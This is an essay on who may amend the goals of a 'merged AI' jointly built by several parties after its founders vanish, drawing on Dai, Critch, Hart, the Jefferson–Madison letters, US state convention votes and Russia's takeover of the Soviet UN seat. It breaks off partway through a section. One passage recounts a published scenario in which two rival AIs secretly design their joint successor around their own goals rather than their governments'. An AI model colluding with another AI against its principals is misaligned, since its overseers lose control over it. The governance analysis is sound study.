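# Who may amend a merged AI after its founders are gone

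## What a merged AI is and who may change its goals

A merged AI is a single AI system that several parties (states, companies or people) build or adopt to pursue a compromise among their goals. Its founding parties are those that make the original agreement and reserve a say in changing it. Amendment authority is the recognised power to change the AI's goals, or the agreement that sets them. Founders would presumably keep that power for themselves, but they can die, go bankrupt, join with rivals or break apart, and a computer system can outlast all of them. Somebody then has to work out who may change the goals, and whether people who came later have any say.

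No merged AI exists. The literature on the idea consists of a few theorems, some mailing-list and forum posts, and a handful of scenarios, and very little of it deals with amendment. Evidence about amendment after the founders are gone has to come from arrangements that have outlived their founders, such as constitutions, treaties, unions of states, charitable trusts and companies.

### How separate parties could end up with one AI

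Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but take on agency costs, the losses owners suffer when the managers acting for them have interests of their own. Dai argued that two AIs would face the same choice with different trade-offs. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function scores each outcome by how much a party wants it) and give it everything they know and own. They would only have to check the third AI while building it, whereas owners have to watch their managers for as long as the company lasts. Dai thought that any society of AIs might keep merging this way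 until only one remained.

Dai included no step for changing the goals afterwards. Part of the saving comes from leaving this step out, because the others would have to keep watching any party that could rewrite the goals.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai described AIs that merge by combining their utility functions. They could get the same result by jointly building a successor with the compromise goals and giving it control of their resources, even if nobody has written down their values as a utility function. According to Dai, an AI that humans can shut down or alter apparently could not merge with one that they can't, or with one that can be altered in a different way. If that is right, who may amend the merged AI is one of the things the parties have to settle before they merge.

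States could take the place of Dai's AIs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI between them. If they can't agree on what it should do, each builds its own, which may lead to an arms race that leaves both less time to make their systems safe. In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the United States and China replace their rival AIs with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. According to an accompanying note, designing such a system is "impossible today" but would be easy once developers could reliably align a superintelligence to any written specification, including a treaty. The swap would still be tricky, since each side could hide data centres running the old AI. In the story, the official goal is the flourishing of both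 countries, but the two old AIs design Consensus-1 around a compromise between their own goals, so the governments that signed the deal are its founders only on paper.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of the decisions that very fast AI progress would force on governments, describes a narrower device called "treaty bots". These would be third-party AIs that verifiably enforce an agreement between two sides, which is hard to arrange between states at present. A treaty bot need not pursue any goals beyond the text it enforces, so it is a merged AI only if that text contains the compromise. The parties could set up such an agreement to persist indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Two states that regret an ordinary treaty can agree to end it, but the founders of this kind of agreement could not change it even if all those still living consented, because nobody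 ever had the authority to amend it.

### A weight in the goals and a vote on changing them

A founder may hold both a weight in the AI's goals and a vote on changing them. The weight still counts after the founder is gone, but the vote counts only if someone casts it. Suppose a city, a water company and a fishing charity build one AI to run a river. The AI maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃, where U₁, U₂ and U₃ score outcomes for the city, the company and the charity, and each weight is one third. If the charity, which cares about salmon, closes, its weight stays in the formula and the AI goes on releasing cold water for the salmon as before, but nobody is left to cast the charity's vote.

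A founder's weight can even grow after the founder is gone. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies founders who disagree about facts as well as about what they want. It shows that fixed weights do not, in general, produce Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one founder without being worse for another. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Both expect 20 if the robot always cuts the cake in half, but 0.9 × 30 = 27 if it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly.

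To act this way, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it then observes. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so the robot gives it all to her. Nobody votes on this change in weights. The calculation uses only the beliefs Alice and Bob held when they acquired the robot, so the robot would still award Alice the whole cake if she had died the night before.

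The opposite can also happen. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, each satisfied only if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes its item. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had slightly better odds and drop the other, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. It would agree only to something close to a coin toss between the two goals. After the toss, the loser's goal has no effect on what the successor does, even if the loser still exists and has a vote under the agreement.

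### What can happen to a founder, and who can hold its vote

People die, and companies and states dissolve. A founder may also split into several parts, unite with another body to form a new one, or be taken over and continue under other control. Its regime or purpose may change while its name stays the same, as when a revolution replaces a government or a charity becomes a business. After a split, the founder's vote has too many claimants rather than none, as after a death. A takeover or change of purpose is easy to miss because somebody keeps casting the vote, perhaps against what the founder built the AI to do.

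Lawyers have three broad ways of dealing with such a right. In succession, the vanished party's rights or duties pass to another party. In continuation, the changed party is treated as the same legal person, so nothing has to pass. In lapse, the right ends because nobody takes it over. How often anyone needs these depends on whom the drafters originally gave the vote to.

| Who holds the vote | When a founder disappears | What people still have to decide |
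|---|---|---|
| A named party ("the fishing charity") | The vote has no holder unless another rule supplies one | Who, if anyone, succeeds it |
| An office ("the head of the fisheries agency") | The next office-holder votes | Who fills the office, and what follows if someone abolishes it |
| A class ("all members") | The remaining members vote | Who counts as a member, and who may admit new ones |
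| The people governed | They vote as before | Who belongs to the people, and how to ask them |

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the weakness of naming a particular party in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him all his life out of something like habit. When Rex dies and his son issues a first order, the subjects' habit of obeying the father doesn't make that order law, because it gives the son no right to command. He has that right from his first day only if people had already accepted, while his father lived, a rule that picks out the lawgiver by description, such as the eldest living descendant in a certain line. Under that rule, Rex was only the person who fitted the description at the time. A river agreement that gives a vote to "the fishing charity", with no rule for who holds the vote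 after it, has the same weakness as a rule to obey Rex.

With the other holders, the difficulty shifts to who chooses them. Whoever appoints the head of the fisheries agency controls a vote on the river, and whoever admits new members can dilute the votes of existing ones. Later generations have a say without anyone's permission only under the arrangement in the last row of the table. These generations include people, or other beings with a claim to a say, who did not exist or had no part when the founders made the agreement.

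### Three founders, one of which dissolves

Suppose the river agreement allows the AI's goals to change only if the city, the company and the charity all agree. The threshold, the number of votes needed to make a change, is three out of three. Ten years later, the charity runs out of money and dissolves. By then, the city and the company both want the AI to stop releasing water for the salmon, which have left the river for good.

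Under lapse, the charity's right ends and, if the agreement reads "all remaining founders", the threshold falls to two out of two. The city and the company can make the change immediately. They can also remove the charity's third and take half each, which is exactly what the charity's veto was meant to prevent. Because they gain from its bankruptcy, they had a reason not to help while it was struggling.

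Under succession, the charity's vote passes to another body, say a national anglers' federation that took on its work. The threshold stays at three, and the federation may refuse. Much depends on who the successor is. If the water company acquires the charity's rights, it holds two votes. Under a unanimity rule, the company gains no new power to block changes because it already had a veto, but the charity's independent veto is gone, so the city and the company can again settle everything between them. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the company would control the goals alone.

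Continuation needs slightly different facts, because a dissolved body leaves nothing to continue. Suppose the trustees had instead turned the charity into a fish-farming business under a new charter, and a court held that it was still the same legal person. The business would keep the charity's vote without any right being transferred or ended, and the threshold would still be three. The other two founders would have no ground for objecting that they never made an agreement with a fish farm.

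If the agreement requires three consents and no rule supplies the third, the result is deadlock. Even if the city and the company agree completely, the AI keeps releasing water for fish that aren't there. Letting the charity's right lapse doesn't prevent this unless the agreement also lowers the threshold, and drafters who provide for one may forget the other. *Treaty-Following AI*, a study of AI agents and treaty compliance, lists among the hurdles for treaties on advanced AI the risk that agents will exploit loopholes in the text. An agreement that doesn't cover a vanished party leaves a wide loophole, since a survivor that profits from the existing goals can block any change to them by insisting on the missing signature.

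The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran its 2025 election on software that needed key shares from all three trustees to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, as Bruce Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and the association had to annul the vote. It started a new election at once and lowered the threshold to two keys out of three, a change that heise online's *WTF* described as a slight weakening of security. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results*, the trustee resigned and the association named a replacement, but the replacement could not decrypt the ballots already cast. If the power to amend a merged AI depended on keys, a court could likewise name a lawful successor who had no means of changing anything. The association could at least hold another vote,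 whereas founders who had already handed their assets to a merged AI might not be able to start again.

### Taking over a right and being bound by it

Suppose the drafters of the river agreement got all of this right. Every founder has a successor, every successor has a working key, and no vacancy lasts longer than a day. Ninety years later, three bodies hold the votes of the city, the company and the charity, and nobody disputes their right to them. The farmers downstream, whose grandparents had no part in the agreement, can see who took over the founders' rights, but they want to know why a bargain among people now dead should decide how much water reaches their fields. This is the dead-hand problem, and better rules of succession do not solve it, because they only settle who speaks for the founders.

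Hart discussed a similar problem using a case from 1944, when an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes, contrary to the Witchcraft Act of 1735. The Act was still law, although nobody in 1944 was in the habit of obeying George II, the king when it was passed. Hart called this puzzle "Why law still?" and compared it with "Why law already?", which asks why a new king's first order is law before anyone has a habit of obeying him. His answer to both was that courts and officials now accept a rule that covers past lawmakers as well as future ones. This explains why the old statute was valid, but it gives the fortune-teller no moral reason to obey it, and it would give the farmers none either.

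The answer also depends on a condition that a merged AI might not meet, because for Hart the old law lasts only while officials continue to accept the rule behind it. A legislature can repeal the statute, and a revolution can abolish the rule itself. A treaty bot built to keep working even if its makers came to regret it would not need that acceptance. It could go on enforcing its terms even if the courts, the officials and the farmers all opposed it. AI-enforced constitutions raise the same worry for a whole state.

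Giving the farmers a vote on amendments would help them less than it seems, because the founders' goals would stay in force until enough people agreed to change them. If the threshold were high, those goals could remain after the founders died even if most voters wanted to change them. Under Thomas Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living, the goals would have to expire unless the living chose to renew them.

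## Jefferson, Madison and the votes that ask each generation again

In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, written in September near the end of his five years as an American diplomat in Paris, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He believed nobody had yet raised the question on either side of the Atlantic. He hoped that Madison, who sat in the new Congress, would write the principle into the preamble of its first law on public revenue.

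### From a dead man's debts to a nation's laws

Jefferson started from a premise he called self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. In Roman law, according to the Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution, The Stewardship Doctrine*, usufruct meant the right to use a thing and keep what it yields without damaging it. A tenant with this right may pick the apples but not cut down the orchard. On this reading, the living owe something to the people who come after them, but nothing to the dead.

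Jefferson next argues that when a landowner dies, his land goes back to society, and whoever gets it next, whether child or creditor, holds it under society's law. That law may make an heir pay the dead man's debts, but the dead man had no natural right to demand it. If he had, he could borrow against several lifetimes of harvests, spend the money, and leave land that in effect belonged to the dead.

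Jefferson then applied this to whole generations. He argued that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can bind a successor, all of them together can't either. Society can set terms between a dead man and his heir, but there is no authority over two generations to do the same for them, and they relate to each other as independent nations do. If Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rents of France, he thought, the French of 1789 would not have had to hand their country over to the Genoese.

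Jefferson applies the same principle to constitutions and laws. The living may govern themselves and their property as they please, but the laws they make depend on their will and end with them. Enforcing a law after that, he writes, is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson's argument relies on two conflicting views of society. He assumes that society outlives a landowner and can take back the land, even though its members change every day, but that it dies with each generation and is replaced by something like a foreign nation. A defender of old constitutions can fairly ask why a society that lasts long enough to take back land can't also last long enough to stay bound by its constitution.

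### How a mortality table gave 19 years

Jefferson had to decide when one generation had given way to the next. He began with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people are born and die every day, so he set the limit at the point when most of those who were adults at the start have died.

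Jefferson based his numbers on a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. He supposed a society in which 23,994 people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. It always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21, and 10,675 people reach 21 every year. Half of the adults living at any time will be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

There is a quick way to do this calculation because the society never changes in size or in its mix of ages. In 19 years, the surviving members of today's adult population will be the people over 40, and there will be as many of them as there are people over 40 now. The time until half of today's adults are dead is therefore the median adult's age minus 21. Because the number of adults stays the same, newcomers will make up half of them at that point too. In a growing population, newcomers would reach a majority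 sooner.

Life expectancy at birth is about 79 years in recent US life tables. With those death rates and 100,000 births a year, a society would have roughly 5.8 million people over 21, and about 2.9 million of them would be over 51. Half of the adults alive at any given time would be dead about 30 years later, or 31 if adulthood starts at 18.

Jefferson's premises don't depend on the figure, but a longer interval makes his rule less useful to the people it was meant to protect. Someone who turned 21 the day after a constitution took effect would have waited until 40 for a say in it, and would now wait until 51. Founders who live longer bind everyone else for longer, and founders who never died, or who could copy their minds, might do so forever.

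Both figures also count the deaths of adults who voted against the constitution. In Buffon's society, newcomers replace about 3% of adults each year. If 51% of adults supported the constitution, and supporters died at the same rate as everyone else, the surviving supporters would be less than half of all adults within eight months. In the modern version this would take a little over a year. So unless newcomers add their own consent, a majority's consent can run out much sooner than the nineteen years an electorate lasts.

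### Why a power of repeal may not be enough

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations are already free because they can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent has conceded each generation's right to decide its own laws. He also denied that repeal was equivalent, because the people can't assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests corrupt their decisions. A law can therefore stay in force after losing its support, unless it has a time limit and needs fresh support to be renewed.

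In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison pointed out that the obstacles keeping a majority from repealing a bad law would also keep it from renewing a good one. In the river agreement, for example, each of the three founders has a veto. If the agreement has no expiry date, the charity can keep the cold water flowing by refusing to sign an amendment. If it expires every 30 years, the company can end all of the AI's goals, including flood control, by refusing to sign the renewal, and it can charge the other two for its signature. Expiry leaves the veto in place but gives the advantage to whichever party would lose least if the agreement ended.

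### What the living owe for the work of the dead

Madison divided a society's acts into its constitution, laws that make promises the legislature can't take back (such as public debts), and ordinary laws. He thought Jefferson's doctrine might hold in theory for constitutions, though not in practice, and that it failed even in theory for debts.

Madison argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, their title covers only the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. A country that borrows to repel an invasion spares many generations the consequences, and 19 years may be too short to repay the money. Madison's condition was that the living should never owe more than they had received, and he admitted that few of the burdens nations had passed down would meet it.

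Madison's argument is a good reason to pay for what one inherits, but a weaker reason to obey the people who left it. He moved from payment to obedience when he wrote that the living can settle the charge only by carrying out the will of the dead. Thomas Paine also distinguished the earth from improvements to it, but he drew a narrower conclusion. In a passage that the Constitutional Law Foundation quotes, he wrote that only the value of an improvement is private property, not the earth beneath it. If the river AI has kept the farmers' fields from flooding, they may owe the founders' successors the value of that protection. They could end that debt by paying it in money, but a permanent veto over the river would have no end.

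Madison's case is harder to dismiss if the improvement would not exist without the promise. The charity might have refused to join unless the salmon kept their share of the water, and then the farmers would have had no flood control. Dai's merging AIs rely on a similar promise. But the promise only has to last long enough to make joining worthwhile for the founders. Jefferson proposed giving authors and inventors an exclusive right for 19 years instead of 14, which suggests he too thought people would create things for a temporary reward.

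### The day after the law expires

Madison had three worries about a constitution with an expiry date. It would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought helped even the most rational government. Regular revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist. And if the constitution lapsed unless society acted to renew it, a failure to act could leave the country with no government.

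How serious the last worry is depends on what happens if the parties don't agree on new goals in time. If the river agreement ended, someone would still have to decide whether to open the dam's gates. The drafters could avoid this by keeping the old goals in force until the parties agreed on new ones, but then anyone who liked the old goals could stall, and the expiry date would do little more than prompt talks. As a compromise, the AI could keep preventing floods while its other goals lapsed. The founders would then have to decide in advance which goals were essential, and a later generation might disagree with their choice.

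Madison's main concern about letting ordinary laws expire was property. If every law lapsed on the same date, so would most property rights, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to start work that took years to produce a return. A farmer on the river would hesitate to plant an orchard, which takes years to bear fruit, three years before the water rules ran out. Staggered dates would help, as would a rule that existing water rights outlast the agreement by a decade or two. Madison showed that it would be dangerous for all laws to expire at once, but under Jefferson's doctrine that would happen only if they all dated from the same year.

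### Silence as agreement

Madison's own solution was tacit assent, meaning that people may be taken to accept established laws if they don't positively object. He argued that Jefferson needed it too. In Madison's view, a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement, not from nature, and in strict theory the agreement applies only to people who have accepted it. If nobody can accept it silently, everyone who comes of age must either expressly accept majority rule or help to pass every law again unanimously.

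Jefferson has no good reply to this. Even under his scheme, a person who turns 21 in the second year of a constitution lives under it for another 17 years without having voted on it. Something other than that person's vote must justify those years, and the same justification might extend to keeping the constitution for a twentieth year.

Silence is evidence of agreement only where people can object without great hardship and where objecting might change something. In 1748 David Hume had mocked the idea that staying in a country means consenting to its government. He compared the subject who stays to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. The silence of the farmers on the river fails this test if the agreement gives them no way to object. Madison himself called the doctrine of tacit consent dangerous in practice, but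 he thought wise government could contain that danger more easily than it could cope with laws that kept expiring. He closed by saying that he would gladly see Congress announce Jefferson's principle as a check on the burdens the living place on their successors, though he had little hope that it would.

### Jefferson's second version

By 1816 Jefferson was asking for less. *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval (1816)* discusses how to reform Virginia's constitution, then 40 years old. Jefferson still held that the dead have no rights and that a new majority arrives about every 19 years. But he now wanted the constitution to provide a "solemn opportunity" to revise it every 19 or 20 years, so that each generation could hand it on with repairs, and he no longer wrote that it would expire. This avoids the interregnum but gives up the principle that old law has no force without renewal.

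Jefferson's arithmetic was less accurate this time. He wrote that two-thirds of Virginia's adults of 1776 had died in the 40 years since. But if half die in 19 years, at least three-quarters should be dead after 38, because the survivors are older and die at a higher rate. Two-thirds in 40 years is roughly right for Americans today.

In the letter, Jefferson also gave a second reason for revising constitutions, which is that institutions have to keep up with discoveries and changing opinions. He compared a society under its ancestors' laws to a man made to wear the coat he had as a boy, but he didn't say how often such changes would require a revision. In 1816 he could use mortality to set the date for both reasons, but longer lives now lengthen the interval between revisions while faster change shortens it. A merged AI built just before a run of new discoveries might need new goals within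 five years, when nearly all its human founders would still be alive.

### Two modern defences of old rules

The political theorist Stephen Holmes took Madison's side in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens. Holmes argued that constitutional rules enable later generations as well as limit them, much as the rules of grammar let people say things. A generation that had to settle how to hold elections before it could decide anything else would be less free than one that inherited a working system. Rules that protect free speech and regular elections also let later majorities discover their mistakes and correct them.

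Founders, however, bind other people as well as themselves, which Ulysses did not. Jon Elster, the philosopher who had done most to popularise the comparison, accepted this point in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Holmes's defence doesn't need the comparison, because inherited rules may be useful whoever made them. But it supports rules about how to decide much more strongly than decisions already made. In the river agreement, it would support keeping the voting procedure, especially if the farmers had votes, but it gives no reason to keep a one-third weight on salmon.

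In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argued that Jefferson had confused self-government with government by whatever people want at present. A person who acts on each new wish and never keeps a commitment is not especially free. Similarly, he thought, a people governs itself by making commitments and keeping them over many years, even when it would rather not. On this view, the United States is one people across generations, so its old constitution is its own commitment rather than an order from strangers.

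Rubenfeld answers Jefferson directly by denying that generations are like separate nations. But his argument depends entirely on there being one people. That assumption is already hard to defend for a constitution whose drafters shut out women and enslaved people, and it would be harder to defend for a merged AI. Two rival states that share an AI are not one people, and neither are a water company and the farmers downstream. Rubenfeld's argument might bind the citizens of one founding state to that state's promise, but it gives no reason why a third country that had no part in the bargain should accept it.

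### Fourteen states that have to ask

Some American states had gone further than Jefferson's second plan before he proposed it. *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions* (Dinan, 2022) recounts that Georgia's constitution of 1789 required a convention in 1795, which in turn required another in 1798. Vermont's council of censors met every seven years and could call a convention to propose reforms. It called ten conventions between 1786 and 1870. New Hampshire began with a compulsory convention and in 1792 switched to asking voters every seven years whether they wanted one.

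Fourteen states must periodically ask their voters whether to hold a constitutional convention. According to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*, Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island ask every 10 years, and Michigan every 16. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma are supposed to ask every 20. These intervals are close to the one Jefferson proposed, but as Madison preferred, the old constitution stays in force unless voters choose to reopen it.

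Of the 250 state conventions Dinan counted, 25 came from compulsory votes like these, most of them in New Hampshire. The last was Rhode Island's, which voters approved in 1984 and which met in 1986. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 later votes up to 2022. Adding Rhode Island in 2024 and Michigan in 2026 makes 38 votes in a row without a convention.

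| Vote | Yes | No | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, 1984 | 53.8% | 46.2% | Convention in 1986 |
| Hawaii, 1996 | 50.6% | 49.4% | No convention, after a dispute over what counts as a majority |
| New Hampshire, 2002 | 49.1% | 50.9% | No convention |
| Maryland, 2010 | 54.4% | 45.6% | No convention, after a similar dispute |
| Michigan, 2010 | 33.4% | 66.6% | No convention |
| New York, 2017 | 17.0% | 83.0% | No convention |
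| Michigan, 2026 (15% of votes counted) | 24.5% | 75.5% | No convention |

Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails* (Dailey, 2026) reports that the Associated Press called the result that evening from the early count in the table. Michigan voters had last approved a convention in 1961. Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan, which disagree about abortion, both opposed this one. *Michigan elections* (House, 2026) puts the opposition's spending at nearly $3 million. Opponents warned that special interests could rewrite the constitution and undo amendments that voters had approved, such as the 2022 amendment protecting access to abortion.

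### Whether a no vote is consent

A vote against calling a convention is better evidence of consent than the silence Madison relied on. Michigan's voters answered a direct question by secret ballot on a fixed date, and most of those who voted chose to leave the constitution alone. Most of them were born after the last convention or were children when it met. If Jefferson's complaint is that nobody asked the living, it doesn't apply to Michigan, which has asked its voters four times since 1963.

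The voters only rejected a convention, though, and people may dislike a constitution and still fear what a convention would put in its place. Dinan reports that voters worry about opening a "Pandora's box", while organised groups worry about losing provisions they already have. The two sides of the abortion debate can't both have been endorsing everything in Michigan's constitution, but each preferred it to a gamble on a new one. That is limited consent, and we can infer little from it about whether the same voters would adopt the constitution if they were starting afresh. They can also amend it piece by piece, as they did in 2022, so they need a convention less.

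The no votes would be easier to read as consent if a yes vote always led to a convention. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted for a convention than against one. According to concon.info, a site that also carries J. H. Snider's pro-convention articles, legislators took advantage of vague wording to require a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including those who skipped the question. Iowa's voters approved a convention in the early 1920s, but the legislature never passed the law needed to hold it. In Dinan's account, legislators fear that a convention will weaken the legislature and that its delegates will run against them for office.

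Oklahoma's legislature has skipped two required votes on whether to call a constitutional convention. Oklahomans last voted on the question in 1970 and should have voted again by 1990 and by 2010. In 1994 the legislature instead asked voters to abolish the requirement. They refused, but the legislature still didn't hold the vote, as concon.info records. In August 2026 the governor, Kevin Stitt, called a vote for 6 April 2027 on his own authority, which led to a dispute with the attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question*. A former legislator then asked the state's supreme court to rule that only the legislature can put the question to voters, News From The States reported.

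Founders who wanted later generations to renew a merged AI's goals would face the same problem, since those who benefit from the existing goals would often be responsible for holding the vote. The founders could have the AI open the vote on a set date, so that no legislature could forget it. They would also have to define a majority in advance and say what happens if a yes vote leads to no change. If voters could choose only between the present goals and an unknown replacement, the American record suggests that they would keep the present goals nearly every time, even if they disliked them.

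### How long constitutions last

Most national constitutions don't last long enough for the dead-hand problem to become serious. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that those written since 1789 have lasted about 19 years on average, and finds that only half last more than nine. A few very old ones, such as that of the United States, raise the average. The match with Jefferson's number is a coincidence, because he calculated his from the ages at which people die, whereas constitutions end when new rulers or new majorities replace them, sometimes after a coup or a lost war.

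Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, involve more groups and go into more detail. The finding about amendment complicates Jefferson's case against repeal. People who can change a constitution in small ways have less reason to throw it out, so a constitution that seems to impose the will of the dead may contain much that the living have added. The figures can't show whether the people under a long-lived constitution are content with it or merely unable to replace it.

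Jefferson warned Kercheval that people with no peaceful way to revise their institutions would use force, and would repeat a cycle of oppression, rebellion and reform forever. Force has ended many constitutions that had no better means of amendment, but it might not work at all on a merged AI that could run the dam without anyone's cooperation.

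## The United Nations Charter after the Soviet Union ended

Michigan's voters can amend the state's constitution even after its drafters have died, because the power belongs to whoever is a voter at the time. States that built a merged AI would more likely copy a treaty and give the power to named parties. The Charter of the United Nations, which 50 states signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, gives five named states a veto over any amendment. The Soviet Union has since ceased to exist, and the People's Republic of China has taken the place of its rival, the Republic of China, but the text still names the original five.

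### Five names and two missing signatures

Article 23 of the Charter names five permanent members of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can order sanctions or military action: the Republic of China, France, the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can veto any Council decision that isn't procedural. *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (Haner, 2026) describes this veto as the Soviet Union's condition for joining, but *Research note on the UN Charter* (van der Merwe and Hadshar) finds that the US Congress insisted on one too.

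Each of the five permanent members can also block amendments to the Charter. Article 108, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Two-thirds of the members must then ratify the change, including all five permanent members. The United Nations now has 193 members, so an amendment needs 129 ratifications, but it would fail if France alone did not ratify it.

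Members have amended the Charter on three occasions, changing four articles, one of them twice. They enlarged two councils and adjusted the voting numbers to match, but never updated the names of the permanent members. Taken literally, the Charter has been impossible to amend since the end of 1991, because all five permanent members must ratify an amendment and one of them, the Soviet Union, no longer exists. If the Soviet right had lapsed, only four permanent members would need to ratify. In practice, Russia holds the Soviet Union's right, and it got that right without an amendment.

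### How Beijing got China's vote

China's seat changed hands before the Soviet Union's did. After the Communists won the civil war in 1949, the government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan and kept casting China's vote until October 1971, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The American Bar Association notes that the decision explicitly covered the permanent seat on the Security Council.

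Members treated the question of China's seat as a dispute about which government represented China. On that view, China had been a member all along, so no one had to inherit its seat and Article 23 did not need amending. The United States opposed the resolution to seat the People's Republic but had no veto in the Assembly, which in 1950 had claimed the leading role in such disputes. A majority of members could therefore decide who held one of the five vetoes, although they could not have abolished it.

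Beijing soon had to consent to Charter amendments as well. In December 1971 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Economic and Social Council to 54 members. The amendment needed China's ratification, which by then only Beijing could give, and it took effect in 1973. No amendment has taken effect since, so Russia has never had to ratify one.

### Sixteen days in December

The Soviet seat was a harder case because the state itself was ending. The Christian Science Monitor's *A UN Dilemma* pointed out in October 1991 that a complete breakup would leave several independent states and a seat the Charter assigned to their former union.

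On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that the Soviet Union was ceasing to exist "as a subject of international law". Eight days later Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said that Russia would keep the Soviet seat anyway. On 19 December UN lawyers advised in an internal memo, since declassified, that the UN would have to work from whatever the republics arranged among themselves (Inter Press Service, 2022).

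Two days later in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Kazakhstan, eleven of the twelve remaining republics, all except Georgia, declared their support for Russia's claim to the Soviet Union's UN membership. Ukraine and Belarus already had their own UN seats, which Stalin had obtained for them in 1945, and they joined Russia in promising to help the others become members. On 24 December Yeltsin wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet membership with the support of these states.

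The wording matters because it determines whether Russia succeeded the Soviet Union or continued it. A new state would have had to apply for membership and win a Security Council recommendation and a vote in the Assembly, but the old state under a new name could skip these steps. In the English text in *The End of the Soviet Union*, the republics support Russia in "taking over" the membership, which sounds like succession. A summary published with the documents of the Commonwealth of Independent States (1991), the association the republics formed, refers to Russia's "continued permanent membership". According to the lawyer Yehuda Blum, Russia first presented itself as a successor, then deliberately changed its description to improve its claim.

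The Secretary-General circulated the letter, no member objected, and Russia's delegates took the Soviet places without a vote. Many diplomats were away for the holidays, and according to James Paul, quoted by Inter Press Service, the Council's president treated their silence as consent. The other permanent members had reasons to keep quiet. Britain and France feared that giving the seat to a group of post-Soviet states would lead to demands for a single European seat in place of their own two. An American official said "the less said the better," according to the American Bar Association.

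This silence is fairly good evidence of agreement, because any UN member could have protested and the republics with the best rival claims had signed a document supporting Russia. But their support was part of a bargain they made in a hurry while the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Ukraine later had reason to regret it.

### Could members take the seat back?

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, told the General Assembly that Russia's membership was not legitimate because the Assembly had never voted to admit it. RTÉ reported that he had earlier complained of people sitting behind a "Russian Federation" sign for over 30 years and "pretending to be a legitimate member".

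In *Removing Russia from the Security Council*, the Cambridge lawyer Thomas Grant makes a legal case for Ukraine to claim the Soviet Union's former seat. He argues that Russia got the seat as part of a settlement among the former republics, and that Ukraine's agreement was essential to it. In his view, Russia destroyed that settlement by invading Ukraine, so the seat is vacant again, as it was in December 1991. Ukraine and Belarus could each have claimed it then, because both were Soviet republics and original UN members, but Grant argues that Belarus has since disqualified itself by helping with the invasion.

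Grant proposed that members of the Security Council challenge the credentials of Russia's representative and accept a Ukrainian representative instead. He considered this a procedural decision, which takes nine votes out of fifteen and allows no veto. Twelve of the Council's members had just voted in the Assembly to condemn the invasion, so he thought nine votes were possible.

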